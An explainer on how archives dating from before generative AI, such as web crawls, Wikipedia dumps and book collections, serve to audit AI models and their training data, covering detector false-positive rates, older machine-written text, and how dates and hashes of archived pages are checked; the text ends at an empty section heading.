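# Archives from before generative AI as reference points for auditing AI models and their training data

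## What are pre-generative archives, and what can be checked against them?

A pre-generative archive is a dated collection of text, unchanged since before AI-written text became common. The usual boundary is the start of 2022 or 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Text counts as AI-written if a language model generated or substantially edited it, which includes an article drafted by a chatbot but not one that was only spell-checked. Such archives include stored copies of web pages, old versions of Wikipedia and printed books. Nobody built them to audit AI, but they have become useful for it because so much recent online writing involves AI that finding out what the web, the language or the published record looked like beforehand requires a copy from the time.

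A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text, called its training corpus, and uses them to predict which words come next. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which the corpus contains little or no text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A chatbot that can search the web may also answer questions about events after its cutoff, using information from the search. Developers of the leading models keep their training corpora secret, so outsiders work from the models' answers and from public collections that probably resemble the corpora.

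### Crawls, dumps and libraries

A web crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and stores what it finds. A capture is one stored copy of a page, with the time the crawler fetched it. A snapshot is a whole collection as it stood on one date. The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes free snapshots of a large part of the web. Common Crawl's database covers 18 years and more than 300 billion pages, and grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Many developers have trained language models on Common Crawl's files, so a researcher who examines an old crawl may be reading the same text a model learned from.

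The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is better suited to following a single page through time because it often holds many captures of the same address. The digital-rights group EFF put the Wayback Machine's holdings at more than one trillion pages in March 2026. For most pages in either collection, the capture time is the best date available. Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only about 10% to 15% of the pages in its crawl samples.

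A dump is a complete export of a database on a given day. The Wikipedia dump of August 2022, for example, holds the text of articles as they stood three months before ChatGPT's release. The US National Library of Medicine similarly issues a full set of records from PubMed, its index of biomedical papers, once a year, with updates in between. Dumps are tidier than crawls because every record has the same fields, and a researcher can compare two years entry by entry.

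Library holdings are the oldest kind. Project Gutenberg offers transcriptions of books that are mostly out of copyright, and national libraries have scanned millions of newspaper pages. The printing fixes the date, so a scan made in 2025 of a newspaper from 1921 still shows a page from 1921, although the searchable transcript beneath the image is new and contains any mistakes the transcription software made. Libraries also hold catalogue records, which give a work's author, title, publisher and year but not its text. Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books*, reports that AI firms buy books from before 2022 in lots of 1,000 to 1 million, and that the book-database company ISBNdb pitches them to AI laboratories as a source of human writing.

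### Contamination, drift and fabrication

People use these archives to check for three kinds of fault in AI models and their data. Two of these are separate problems that are both called contamination. Corpus contamination is the presence of AI-written text in a collection that its users assume to be human-written. A linguist who counts words on web pages from 2025 to learn how people write will partly be counting words written by chatbots. Test contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training corpus. If a bar exam and its sample answers were online before the model's knowledge cutoff, a high score may reflect memory more than legal reasoning.

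Drift is change over time, and it can occur in the world, the language, the record, or a model's answers. The August 2022 Wikipedia dump lists Boris Johnson as British prime minister, which was correct that month but has since changed. Language changes too, as when "zoom" became an ordinary verb for making a video call. The record changes when a publisher rewrites an article after publication, so that today's page no longer matches the capture from 2019. A model's answers change when a chatbot replies differently to the same question after an update. Any of these changes can cause a mismatch between an archive and a chatbot's answer, so it is premature to call the mismatch a model error before working out which one is responsible.

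Fabrication is the invention of a fact, quotation or source that does not exist. A user of the programmers' forum Hacker News described an example in June 2025, in a thread mirrored on the site frontpage. The user remembered a productivity program for MS-DOS, the operating system of early personal computers, that had the game Connect Four in one of its menus, and asked several chatbots for its name. The program was AutoSketch, a drawing tool, but the chatbots gave a different wrong answer each time. Other readers tried the question with mixed results. Google's Gemini replied that it knew of no such program, which was unhelpful but not a fabrication. Then someone found a copy of the old AutoSketch installation disk, searched it for the word "game", and found the rules of play.

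In that story, a file that predated the chatbots settled a question they had been guessing about. Those models are long out of date, but the same check would work on current ones. The thread also put the answer on a public web page, which made the question unreliable for testing later models. Any model trained on that page could repeat the answer, so a correct reply would no longer show that the model had stopped guessing.

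### What each use requires of the archive

The AutoSketch disk served as an answer key. An archive can also serve as a control sample, a time boundary or a record that something existed, and each use depends on a different assumption about what the archive contains.

Control samples are for testing AI detectors. A detector is a program that takes a passage and estimates whether a language model wrote it. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it correctly flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 web pages are AI-written, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It will flag 90 of the AI-written pages and 45 of the 900 human ones. That makes 135 flags, and anyone who takes them at face value will report 13.5% where the truth is 10%. Correcting the figure requires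 the false-positive rate, and old text supplies it. If people wrote all of 1,000 pages captured before ChatGPT, then every flag among them is a false alarm, and 50 flags give the 5%. (Sensitivity has to come from elsewhere, since it takes texts that a model is known to have written.)

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly samples from the Wayback Machine that begin in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The detector's estimate of the AI-written share of new websites was zero before the release and roughly 35% by mid-2025. If the detector had flagged a tenth of the pre-release sites, the later figure would be much weaker evidence of growth in AI-written sites.

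A control sample must contain only human-written text, or so little machine-written text that it doesn't affect the result. It must also resemble the material under test, because a false-positive rate measured on newspaper articles from 2015 may not hold for product descriptions from 2025. The sample doesn't need to be factually accurate.

When an archive is used to set a time boundary, only the date matters. If a crawler captured a page on 3 May 2021, the text existed by that day, so a model with a 2023 knowledge cutoff could have learned from it. The capture does not show that a model with a 2020 cutoff was not trained on the text, because the author may have written it ten years before the capture. Historical language models also depend on dates, since their makers train them only on text from before a chosen year. The danger there is temporal leakage, in which later information gets into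 the training text.

An archive is a reliable reference point only if its dates are correct and its stored copies haven't changed since those dates. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, an article on the website of Harvard's law and technology journal, warns that people can easily alter date stamps. A date that the archive itself recorded when it captured a file is therefore more reliable than one that came with the file.

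An archive used as an answer key has to be accurate, and the question has to match what the archive records. Pant (2025), in *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset*, gives an invented example. On 8 April 2019 a local newspaper reports that 300 people attended a council hearing, and the next day an editor corrects the number to 30. The right answer is 300 if the question is what the paper first reported, but 30 if it is how many people attended according to the corrected record. A researcher who had saved only the first version would mark a chatbot wrong for answering 30 to the question about attendance. Pant, a former technology chief at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, therefore argues that archives should keep reports and corrections together. Even the corrected number may differ from the actual attendance, though the two usually match.

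A record of existence can be used to check only whether a book, article or web page ever existed. Suppose a chatbot cites a 2014 paper from a medical journal. A genuine PubMed entry with that author, title and year is enough to show that the paper exists, though its findings may be unsound or the chatbot may have misdescribed them. How much a missing entry shows depends on how complete the collection is over the range where the work should appear. It is strong evidence of fabrication if PubMed indexes the journal in full, but hardly any evidence if the paper is supposed to be from a regional journal that PubMed doesn't index.

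An archive may be useful for one of these purposes and poor for another. A 2019 crawl of conspiracy forums would be an adequate control sample for newer forum posts, but a very poor source for checking facts. A library catalogue is excellent for checking whether a book exists, but it is no help in testing a detector because it contains almost no prose.

### The comparison with low-background steel

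Writers on the subject often liken pre-generative archives to low-background steel. Steelmaking forces air or oxygen through molten iron. After the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, that air carried traces of fallout into the metal. The amounts were tiny, but they disturbed instruments built to measure very faint radiation, so makers of these instruments looked for older steel, much of it in ships. The Register (2025) mentions the German fleet that its own admiral sank in 1919, and Pant describes a shielded room in Richland, Washington, built partly from the hull of the battleship USS *Indiana*.

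The comparison between low-background steel and text is almost as old as ChatGPT. Pant found it in a post of 5 December 2022 by the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald, who likened steel for sensitive detectors to data collected before 2022. In March 2023 John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, set up a website named after the steel. *The Low-Background Steel of AI* (Rickard, 2023) applied the idea to training data that June, and *Scientific American* used it in July. Graham-Cumming told The Register that the analogy "just popped into my head" and that he did not recall whether he had come up with it.

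Graham-Cumming's site links to collections held elsewhere. He did not announce it until June 2025, in a blog post that described the contents as "created prior to the explosion of AI-generated content". *Scientists once hoarded pre-nuclear steel; now we're hoarding pre-AI content* (Edwards, 2025) lists some of the entries: the August 2022 Wikipedia dump, Project Gutenberg, the Library of Congress's photographs, and the Arctic Code Vault, a copy of open-source software that GitHub stored in a former coal mine in February 2020. Graham-Cumming wrote on Hacker News that he wanted to keep track of "stuff that we know humans made". He did not object to AI content as such, and he told The Register that he was not sure whether contaminated training data was a problem.

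Some people worry about model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose the rarer parts of what they should have learned. Pant cites experiments by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in which this happened even when a tenth of the original data was kept. The main reply, from Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, is that the damage is limited when developers keep all the original human data and add generated text to it. However, the "original" data in their language experiments were machine-generated stories.

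The steel comparison describes the archives only partly. Fallout in the air declined after the 1963 test-ban treaty, and new steel is now clean enough for nearly every purpose, but nothing suggests that the web will recover in the same way. Text collections also go out of date, which steel does not. One from 2021 does not cover 2026, and it resembles current writing less every year. Radioactivity is a single property, but people who call a text contaminated may mean that it is false, bland, or of unknown origin. Pant objects that saying AI was involved in a text does not identify what is wrong with it.

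Steel and text differ most in how they can be tested. A physicist can measure a piece of steel's radioactivity with a counter, without knowing which ship the steel came from. No instrument does this for text. A detector infers a passage's origin from its wording, and how well this works is disputed. Rickard called AI output "relatively undetectable" in 2023. In 2026, Dolezal and colleagues judged detection reliable for the time being but sometimes impossible for very short passages, and they discarded any page whose longest paragraph had fewer than 100 words. Even a good detector has to be tested on human-written text to measure its false alarms, and the usual evidence that people wrote the text is its age. The date is therefore a good but imperfect substitute for direct measurement. It is imperfect because machines were already writing some news before ChatGPT. Pant notes that the Associated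 Press was publishing automated reports on company earnings by June 2015.

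## How human, accurate and complete is the record from before 2022?

Like the Associated Press, Bloomberg automated some of its writing. By 2019 it was using a program called Cyborg in nearly a third of its articles, according to *Machine-Made Media* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023). Programs of this kind mostly put figures into ready-made sentences. No language model produced their output, so it was machine-written but not AI-written.

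People who use old text as a reference point may assume that people wrote it, that it is true, or that it covers what people knew at the time. Each assumption can be wrong even when the others are right. For example, a Wikipedia hoax is false even though a person wrote it, and a patent translated by a machine may still be accurate.

### Where to draw the line

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model that could write a plausible news article, in stages during 2019. Some researchers therefore look for human-written text from 2019 or earlier. *GPT-Sentinel* (2023), a project to detect ChatGPT's writing, used a collection of web pages from 2019, on the grounds that programs were unlikely to have written them.

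GPT-3 followed in June 2020 as a paid service. Nine months later, more than 300 applications were using it and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) counts 156 billion words and punctuation marks in C4, a widely used training corpus made from a crawl of April 2019. GPT-3 was producing that much text about every five weeks. Most of GPT-3's output probably never reached a public web page, because the applications OpenAI described did things like summarise customer feedback, answer searches and supply dialogue for interactive stories.

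Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, treat web pages from before January 2022 as human-written. Their control sample comes from 30 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2019 to December 2021. They concede that GPT-2 and GPT-3 generated some web pages in those years, but they treat the amount as negligible and count any such pages their detector flags as false positives. A second detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from these crawls, which supports this assumption. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI detection in Russian, uses the same cutoff and confirms the dates of its 803 human texts by two independent methods.

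News from the start of 2022 also looks human-written. Hanley and Durumeric's detector flagged 0.88% of that January's articles on mainstream sites and 0.39% on misinformation sites. Its false-positive rate was about 1%, so all of those flags could be false alarms. However, the result is weak evidence about template-written news, because most of the detector's examples of human writing were news articles from 2018, and some of those may have been automated reports that it learned to classify as human.

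The latest candidate for a cutoff is the day ChatGPT was released. *Deciphering Textual Authenticity* (2024) uses that date to justify treating samples from as late as early 2022 as human-written, but acknowledges that nobody can be certain people alone wrote every entry.

| Dividing line | Language models whose text it admits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's release, 2019 | Almost none | Nearly all the control crawls that Visokay and colleagues use, and all writing about the pandemic |
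| GPT-3's release, June 2020 | GPT-2 | About half of those crawls |
| 1 January 2022 | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Five crawls from 2022 |
| 30 November 2022 | GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first GPT-3.5 models | Nothing from before ChatGPT |

An early cutoff also makes the sample less like current writing. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) warns that detectors trained only on old text may start to flag human writing because the language has changed. January 2022 is a sensible default cutoff for English web pages. It loses only five crawls compared with a cutoff on the day of ChatGPT's release, and it excludes output from the GPT-3.5 models on which OpenAI based ChatGPT. A project that needs text with no language-model output, and can do without recent vocabulary, should stop at 2018.

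### Machine-written text older than all four dates

None of these lines excludes machine translation, which has been free online since 1997. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for it in Common Crawl snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020. They grouped 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages into sets that were translations of one another, and used a program to score the quality of a sample. The average score fell from 74.5 for sentences that existed in two languages to 68.3 for those that existed in eight or more. Human translators would have no obvious reason to do worse as the number of languages grew, so the most likely explanation is that machines produced most of the translations of sentences that existed in many languages.

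The paper's 57.1% figure is the share of sentences with a translation that existed in at least three languages, not the machine-translated share of the web. It leaves out every sentence for which the researchers had no translation. Only 9.4% of all English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a translation, and many of these must be the originals.

The problem is far worse in languages with little text online. In the ten smallest languages of the collection, translated sentences appeared in an average of 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten largest. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in the smaller languages, though they could not estimate the percentage. Their figures may be somewhat high because the tool that matched the sentences favoured machine translations over human ones. Much of the material was also of poor quality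 before translation. It included short advice articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy, apparently written in English to earn advertising money.

Some machine translation ends up in English corpora too. C4's largest single source, measured in words, is Google's patent site, which machine-translates foreign patents into English. Dodge and colleagues' table lists about 90,700 patents, of which some 9,600 come from offices that require a language other than English, such as Japan's, China's and Korea's. Fewer than 9,600 may be machine translations, since many of these offices also accept translations from the applicant. Either way, they are so few among C4's 365 million documents that a random sample would hardly ever include one, but they could make up a tenth of a sample of technical English from the patent site.

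Reeves and Simperl (2025) report in *Machines in the Margins* that Wikipedia's first bot wrote articles from US census results, and that programs generated more than half of the articles in the Vietnamese and Serbo-Croatian editions. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022) notes that many English articles were also created by bots and have hardly changed since. The most extreme case is the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Nearly all of its six million articles were created by programs, mainly one called Lsjbot, which does not use a language model.

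Filtering out the accounts that Wikipedia labels as bots does not remove all automated articles. In the Egyptian Arabic edition, every article is attributed to a registered user and none to a bot. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) found that one user had created 1.44 million articles, or 88.57% of the edition, largely by putting English articles through templates and Google Translate. The count dates from 2024, but the practice is older. In May 2020, Wikipedia's global administrators revoked the user's special permissions, partly for creating articles en masse without authorisation.

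The choice of articles affects how much of this a researcher finds. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) describes an audit of 889 articles on concepts that many language editions cover. The audit flagged 13.3% as the work of bots or of Wikipedia's translation tool. The share was 41.5% in Swahili but only 13% in Vietnamese, even though programs generated most of the Vietnamese edition. One likely reason is that bots tend to write about minor places and species, which such an audit would seldom include. The audit also identified bots by usernames ending in "bot", so it would have missed the Egyptian account.

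Spam is harder to count. In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, Bahri, Metzler and colleagues (2020) ran a GPT-2 detector on 500 million English web pages. The highest-scoring pages included strings of search keywords, sites that sold student essays, text that seemed to have been translated out of English and back, and nonsense paragraphs hidden on pornographic pages. The share of low-quality pages jumped at the start of 2019. The researchers suggest that better text generators may be the reason, but they give no figure for machine-written pages. Their detector could hardly have supplied one, because its score tracked how badly a page read, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

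Machine-written text has also got into scientific journals. In 2005, MIT students released SCIgen, a joke program that assembles nonsense computer-science papers from stock phrases. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* reports a systematic search that found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers, or about 75 per million papers in computing.

Rewriting software is probably a bigger source. Some authors disguise copied passages with programs that swap words for synonyms, which can turn "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness". In *Tortured phrases* (2021), Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov searched for such expressions and found a concentration of them in the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. They then ran a GPT-2 detector on 389 abstracts that the journal had accepted in under 30 days. The detector scored 81% of them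 at least 0.9 out of 1, compared with 3% of about 139,000 abstracts from the same publisher's journals in 2021.

The researchers could not determine from the detector's scores how the authors had produced the text. When they used Google Translate to put 50 carefully edited mathematics abstracts into Chinese and back, a fifth scored at least 0.9, though none of the originals had. The journal's authors may have generated their abstracts, rewritten other people's or translated their own. Translating their own would be much less serious as misconduct, but it would still make the abstracts unsuitable as samples of human English.

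### How errors survive

SCIgen papers are easy to spot, but many remain in the published record. Publishers withdrew more than 120 of them in 2014. Of the 243 in the later search, publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently removed 34. The other 197 were still online without a warning, and some were on sale. Similarly, a screening tool had flagged more than 18,000 articles with at least five tortured phrases by early 2025, but publishers had retracted only about 2,900, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025).

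Snapshots taken before a paper was retracted don't show the retraction. A PubMed file from 2009, for example, has no notice that *The Lancet* retracted its 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, because the journal did so only in 2010. Old archives also contain scientific claims that were made in good faith and later superseded. Medical textbooks of the 1970s attributed stomach ulcers largely to stress and acid, but researchers later showed that a bacterium causes many of them. Those textbooks are still the right source for what doctors believed in 1975, but not for what causes ulcers.

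An error can look well supported because many sources repeat it, so agreement between archives is good evidence only if they got their information independently. In 2008 an American student wrote in Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that the animal was also known as the Brazilian aardvark, a name he had made up. Newspapers copied it, Wikipedia then cited a newspaper as evidence for it, and the invention lasted about six years before *The New Yorker* told the story in 2014. Anyone who checked a 2012 Wikipedia dump against newspapers of the time could have found that they agreed, although both were repeating the student's joke.

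Invented references also predate chatbots. Cabanac and colleagues describe an article on blockchain finance, online since November 2020, whose reference list includes works that do not exist or that they could not identify. Some of the links are dead and others lead to unrelated publications. A chatbot that repeats one of those references is citing a missing work, but it did not invent the reference.

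Scanning adds mistakes that were never on the printed page. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a historical language model on old books and had to rejoin words that the transcription software had split. They also had to delete library stamps and catalogue numbers that Harvard had added later. They mention that an earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Some of the foreign patents in C4 were transcribed by software and then machine-translated, so the translation program worked from text that included any transcription errors.

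### What the collections leave out

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 39.0% of the pages with enough text to analyse in Common Crawl's first snapshot of 2019 were in English only. Another 23.9% combined English with at least one other language, and 35.8% contained no English. Only about one person in five speaks English, so the crawl is badly skewed as a record of what people knew. The skew matters less when comparing old crawls with new ones, because the mix has hardly changed. English-only pages still made up 35.9% of the total in August 2026.

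The imbalance between countries is greater still. Dodge and colleagues located the servers hosting 175,000 of C4's pages and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 American pages there were 340 from India, 10 from the Philippines, 6 from Pakistan and 3 from Nigeria, all countries with tens of millions of English speakers. The real gap is probably smaller, because a server's location is a poor guide to where the author is. A shop in Lagos may well rent space in a data centre in Virginia. Even so, C4 is unlikely to contain much local news from Nigeria.

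Cleaning can remove more of the record than intended. C4's makers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities and sexual terms. This removed 30 million documents and about a fifth of the remaining text. It disproportionately removed pages in African American English and pages about gay and lesbian people, and it also removed some pages about medicine, religion or infant care. The original crawl still has those pages, so researchers can recover them from there.

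Large book collections are lopsided in other ways. Luo and colleagues drew on ten sources, including parliamentary debates, court proceedings and pamphlets, to get a broad sample of English from 1700 to 1913. But Harvard Library's books supplied 97.68% of the text, most of it from the nineteenth century. The records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, preserve something of how ordinary people spoke, but they made up just 0.07% of the text.

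The best-known criticism of this kind concerns Google Books, whose word counts many researchers have used to trace cultural change. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, object that the collection is in effect a library with one copy of each book. A bestseller counts no more than a book that nobody read, and one prolific author can noticeably raise a phrase's count. Scientific and technical works also take up a growing share of the collection through the twentieth century, so phrases typical of academic writing become more frequent even if ordinary usage stays the same. Pechenick and colleagues found only one of the English datasets, the second version of the fiction collection, largely free of this effect. These problems make Google Books less reliable for measuring popularity and change over time, but they don't weaken it as evidence that a phrase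 was in print by 1890.

### Which defects matter for which use

A control sample can be full of falsehoods as long as people wrote nearly all of it, and a little AI-written text does limited harm. The detector in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, flagged 13.5% of pages where the truth was 10%. To get back to the true figure, a researcher subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share and divides by the gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate:

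(13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 10%

Suppose a language model wrote 1% of the control sample. The detector flags 5.85% of that sample, the researcher treats this as the false-positive rate, and the estimate for today's pages drops to 9.1%. Visokay and colleagues therefore say that any early AI-written text in their control crawls makes their estimates too low.

If old machine translation is equally common in the old and new crawls, the false alarms it causes largely cancel out in a study of the growth of AI-written text. It would still distort an estimate of how often a detector wrongly flags people's own writing, so such a study in Swahili or Cebuano would need texts with known authors. A control sample from C4 would also be a poor test of whether a detector raises more false alarms on African American English, because the word list used to filter C4 removed so much text in that dialect.

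An answer key has to be true, whether a person or a bot wrote it. If a bot correctly copied a town's population from the 2000 census into an article, that article is a good source for how many people the census counted there, but it is useless as a sample of human prose. The coati article is a fine sample of human writing, although it gave the wrong name for the animal.

An archive used as a time boundary can contain spam, because only the date of the text matters. The main risk is later additions. Even a modern library stamp in a scan of a Victorian novel is enough to put present-day information into a historical language model. An archive used as a record of which publications exist can also contain nonsense, since a paper generated by SCIgen is a real publication if it appeared in a journal, but gaps are a serious weakness for this use, more so than any other flaw.

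## What does an archive's date prove?

A cutoff such as 1 January 2022 is useful only if the dates on the texts are right. Most web pages have several dates, which can be years apart. A web archive can establish only one of them, the date its crawler received the page.

### From request to replay

Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, followed a small test page through the Internet Archive. The page consisted of a stylesheet, a university's logo, and an HTML file containing the text and layout code. The researchers asked the archive to save it on 25 July 2019.

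The archive's crawler requested the page from its server, as a browser would. The server sent back the HTML file and some headers, which are lines of information about the file, such as its type. Crawlers usually store such responses in a WARC (Web ARChive) file, which holds many records one after another. Each record gives the address, the time of capture, the headers and the content, and usually a digest, which is a short string computed from the content that works like a fingerprint. The crawler requested the stylesheet and the logo separately, so each part of the page has its own record and capture time.

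An index lists each record's address, capture time and digest, along with its location in a WARC file. When someone opens the capture, replay software looks up the entry and extracts the record. It then adds a banner with the capture time and rewrites the links so that the browser fetches the logo from the archive instead of the university. The archived address of the test page contains the number 20190725212938, which stands for 21:29:38 on 25 July 2019. If the logo from that second is unavailable, the software substitutes the copy closest in time, in this case one from 05:49 the same day.

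Common Crawl publishes its WARC files, so researchers can read the stored records directly. The Internet Archive generally doesn't, and most people see its captures only through replay. Many archives offer a "raw" version of a capture, without the banner or rewritten links.

### The latest possible date

Suppose a page carries the date 12 March 2019 and an archive captured it on 14 August 2021. If the capture is sound, the text was written no later than 14 August 2021. The author may have written it that day, in 2019, or in 1995 for a different website. The printed date is some evidence for 2019, but whoever runs the site can print any date there. The page therefore qualifies for a control sample with a cutoff of January 2022, but not for one with a cutoff of June 2020, when GPT-3 was released, unless someone finds a capture from before then with the same text.

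Publishers sometimes change an article's text without changing its date. The Internet Archive's *Digital archives* (2024) describes a *New York Times* article that originally mentioned choosing death as a solution to debt. The newspaper replaced the passage without a notice and kept the original publication date. Earlier captures in the Wayback Machine showed the original wording. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) checked web references in scholarly papers and found that the content of more than 75% had changed since they were cited. Someone who downloads a page dated 2019 from the live web in 2026 therefore has little evidence that its wording is older than 2026.

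A second capture can show when a passage appeared on the page. If a capture from 1 March 2021 lacks a paragraph that the August capture includes, the site's owner added it between those dates, though it may have been written earlier.

Other archives get their dates differently. Wikipedia's servers record the time of each edit, so an editor can't backdate a revision by typing an old date into the article. Books and newspapers have a printed date, but cataloguers can record it incorrectly. For example, a digital library might file every volume of a journal under the year of its first issue.

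### Hashes and trusted timestamps

Anyone who controls a WARC file can change the capture times in its records, but cryptographic hashes make such changes detectable.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make another file that matches a given SHA-256 hash. (With the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, people can make two files that share a hash, but there is no known practical way to match the hash of a file someone else made.) If an archive published a file's hash in 2021 and the file still produces that hash in 2026, its contents have not changed.

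This argument needs proof that the hash itself dates from 2021. One way to get it is a trusted timestamp under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001:

1. The archive computes the file's hash and sends it to a timestamping authority, which never sees the file.
2. The authority attaches the current time and signs the hash and the time together with its secret key.
3. The archive keeps the signed result, known as a token.
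4. Years later, anyone can hash the file again, compare the result with the token, and use the authority's public key to check the signature.

The weak point is the authority. If its clock is wrong, or if someone steals its key, a token can carry a false date.

OpenTimestamps, a free system that the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd created, needs no such authority. It relies instead on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger of transactions that thousands of computers hold in full. Slides from the SFSCON (2025) free-software conference contrast the two methods. OpenTimestamps servers collect hashes from many users, join them in pairs and hash each pair. They repeat this with the results until one hash remains, then write it into a Bitcoin transaction. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets one transaction cover an unlimited number of files, according to Todd.

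Each user gets a proof that lists the neighbouring hashes on the way from their file to the top of the tree. To check it, someone hashes the file, combines the result with each neighbour in turn, and looks for the final hash in the blockchain. The block's timestamp is accurate to within a few hours. Fassbender (2026) points out in *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* that the checker needs a valid copy of the Bitcoin data but doesn't have to contact the timestamping service. The proofs stay short because each additional level doubles the number of files a tree can hold, so thirty levels are enough for a billion files.

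In 2017 Todd used the system to timestamp 750 million files from the Internet Archive. Nelson (2018) notes in *Blockchain Can Not Be Used To Verify Replayed Archived Web Pages* that these were items such as books, films and software, not the Wayback Machine's captures of websites. Bitcoin Magazine's headline, *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*, is therefore an overstatement.

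A hash can reveal only changes made after it was first computed. If somebody altered a 2019 page in 2024, the page will no longer match a hash published in 2021, but it will match one first computed in 2026. Hashing old collections now is still worthwhile because it will expose future changes, but it can't show that a collection was intact in 2022. Some collections have earlier hashes. Wikimedia publishes a list of hashes with each Wikipedia dump, so anyone with a copy of the August 2022 list that verifiably dates from that month could use it to check a dump file downloaded today.

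Neither a hash nor a timestamp proves who wrote a text, whether it is true, or whether anything is missing. A nonsense paper generated by SCIgen can have a valid timestamp, and so can a book with its last chapter missing. A timestamp also doesn't show that a text was the only version. Someone could timestamp ten different election forecasts and later publish only the one that came true.

### Pages with parts from different years

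A replayed page can be wrong even when every stored record is intact, because the date in the banner applies only to the HTML file. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) examines a weather forecast that the Internet Archive captured on 9 December 2004. The page needed 128 other parts. The archive had captured the oldest of them 1.8 months before the HTML file and the newest 8.1 years after it. The replay showed a page that no visitor in 2004 could have seen, with cloud and rain icons from ten hours after the forecast beside a clear satellite picture from nine months after it.

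A late capture is not always an error, since a logo may stay the same for ten years. To separate harmless cases from real ones, Ainsworth and colleagues use the Last-Modified header, in which a server can state when a file last changed. Let P be the time when the archive captured the page's HTML file, C the time when it captured a picture on the page, and M the picture's last modification:

- If M ≤ P < C, the picture already existed in that form when the archive captured the page.
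- If P < M ≤ C, it did not, and the replay is wrong.

If the only capture of the picture is older than the page, the picture may have changed in between, so the researchers rate the match as possible at best. Files without the header are usually generated afresh for each visitor, and the researchers class these as probably wrong. The test also depends on the original server reporting M correctly.

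In *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015), the same researchers measured how common the problem was. At most 38.7% of the replayed pages had parts that were consistent in time, and at most 17.9% were both consistent and complete. Fetching missing parts from other archives made pages 3.1% to 4.1% more complete on average but reduced their consistency.

These figures overstate the problem with replay for most work on text, because they count every image and stylesheet, and a background picture from the wrong year doesn't affect a study of the words. The risk is greater when a script loads the article or the comments from a separate file. Occasionally the HTML file itself is from the wrong date. In November 2017, Aturban and colleagues requested a church's home page as of 28 August 2008 and received it. When they requested the same address in December, the Wayback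 Machine redirected them to a capture from 2009 with different content. Anyone who downloads captures in bulk should record the address each download actually came from, since the date in the requested address may be wrong.

### Why outsiders can't simply hash the replay

The hash of a replayed page often changes over time, so hashing is an unreliable way to confirm a year later that the page is still the same. Aturban and colleagues downloaded each of 16,627 captures from 17 public archives 39 times over 422 days, from November 2017 to January 2019. Each time, they computed one hash for the page and all its parts, leaving out banners and other material that they expected to vary. The hash stayed the same for only 11.55% of the captures. The other 88.45% gave at least two hashes, and 16.06% of all the captures gave a new hash on every download.

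The causes they describe were mostly innocent. A US Fish and Wildlife Service page contained a script that picked one of three header pictures at random. In another case, a picture was missing from the Wayback Machine, and the researchers' request prompted the archive to fetch it from the live web, so the page looked different the next day. The archive Perma.cc used an outside security service that disguised email addresses differently each time. An outsider who sees only that the hash has changed can't distinguish these cases from tampering.

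Hashing works well on stored WARC files, but getting access to them is difficult. The Internet Archive's index gives digests that a researcher can check against the raw version of a capture. This check can produce false alarms because the digest depends on whether the server sent the page compressed. A digest from the archive also doesn't protect against the archive's staff or an intruder, who could change both the page and the digest. Aturban and colleagues cite a standard checklist for digital archives that, for this reason, recommends storing hashes separately from the content.

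### Attacks through the replay

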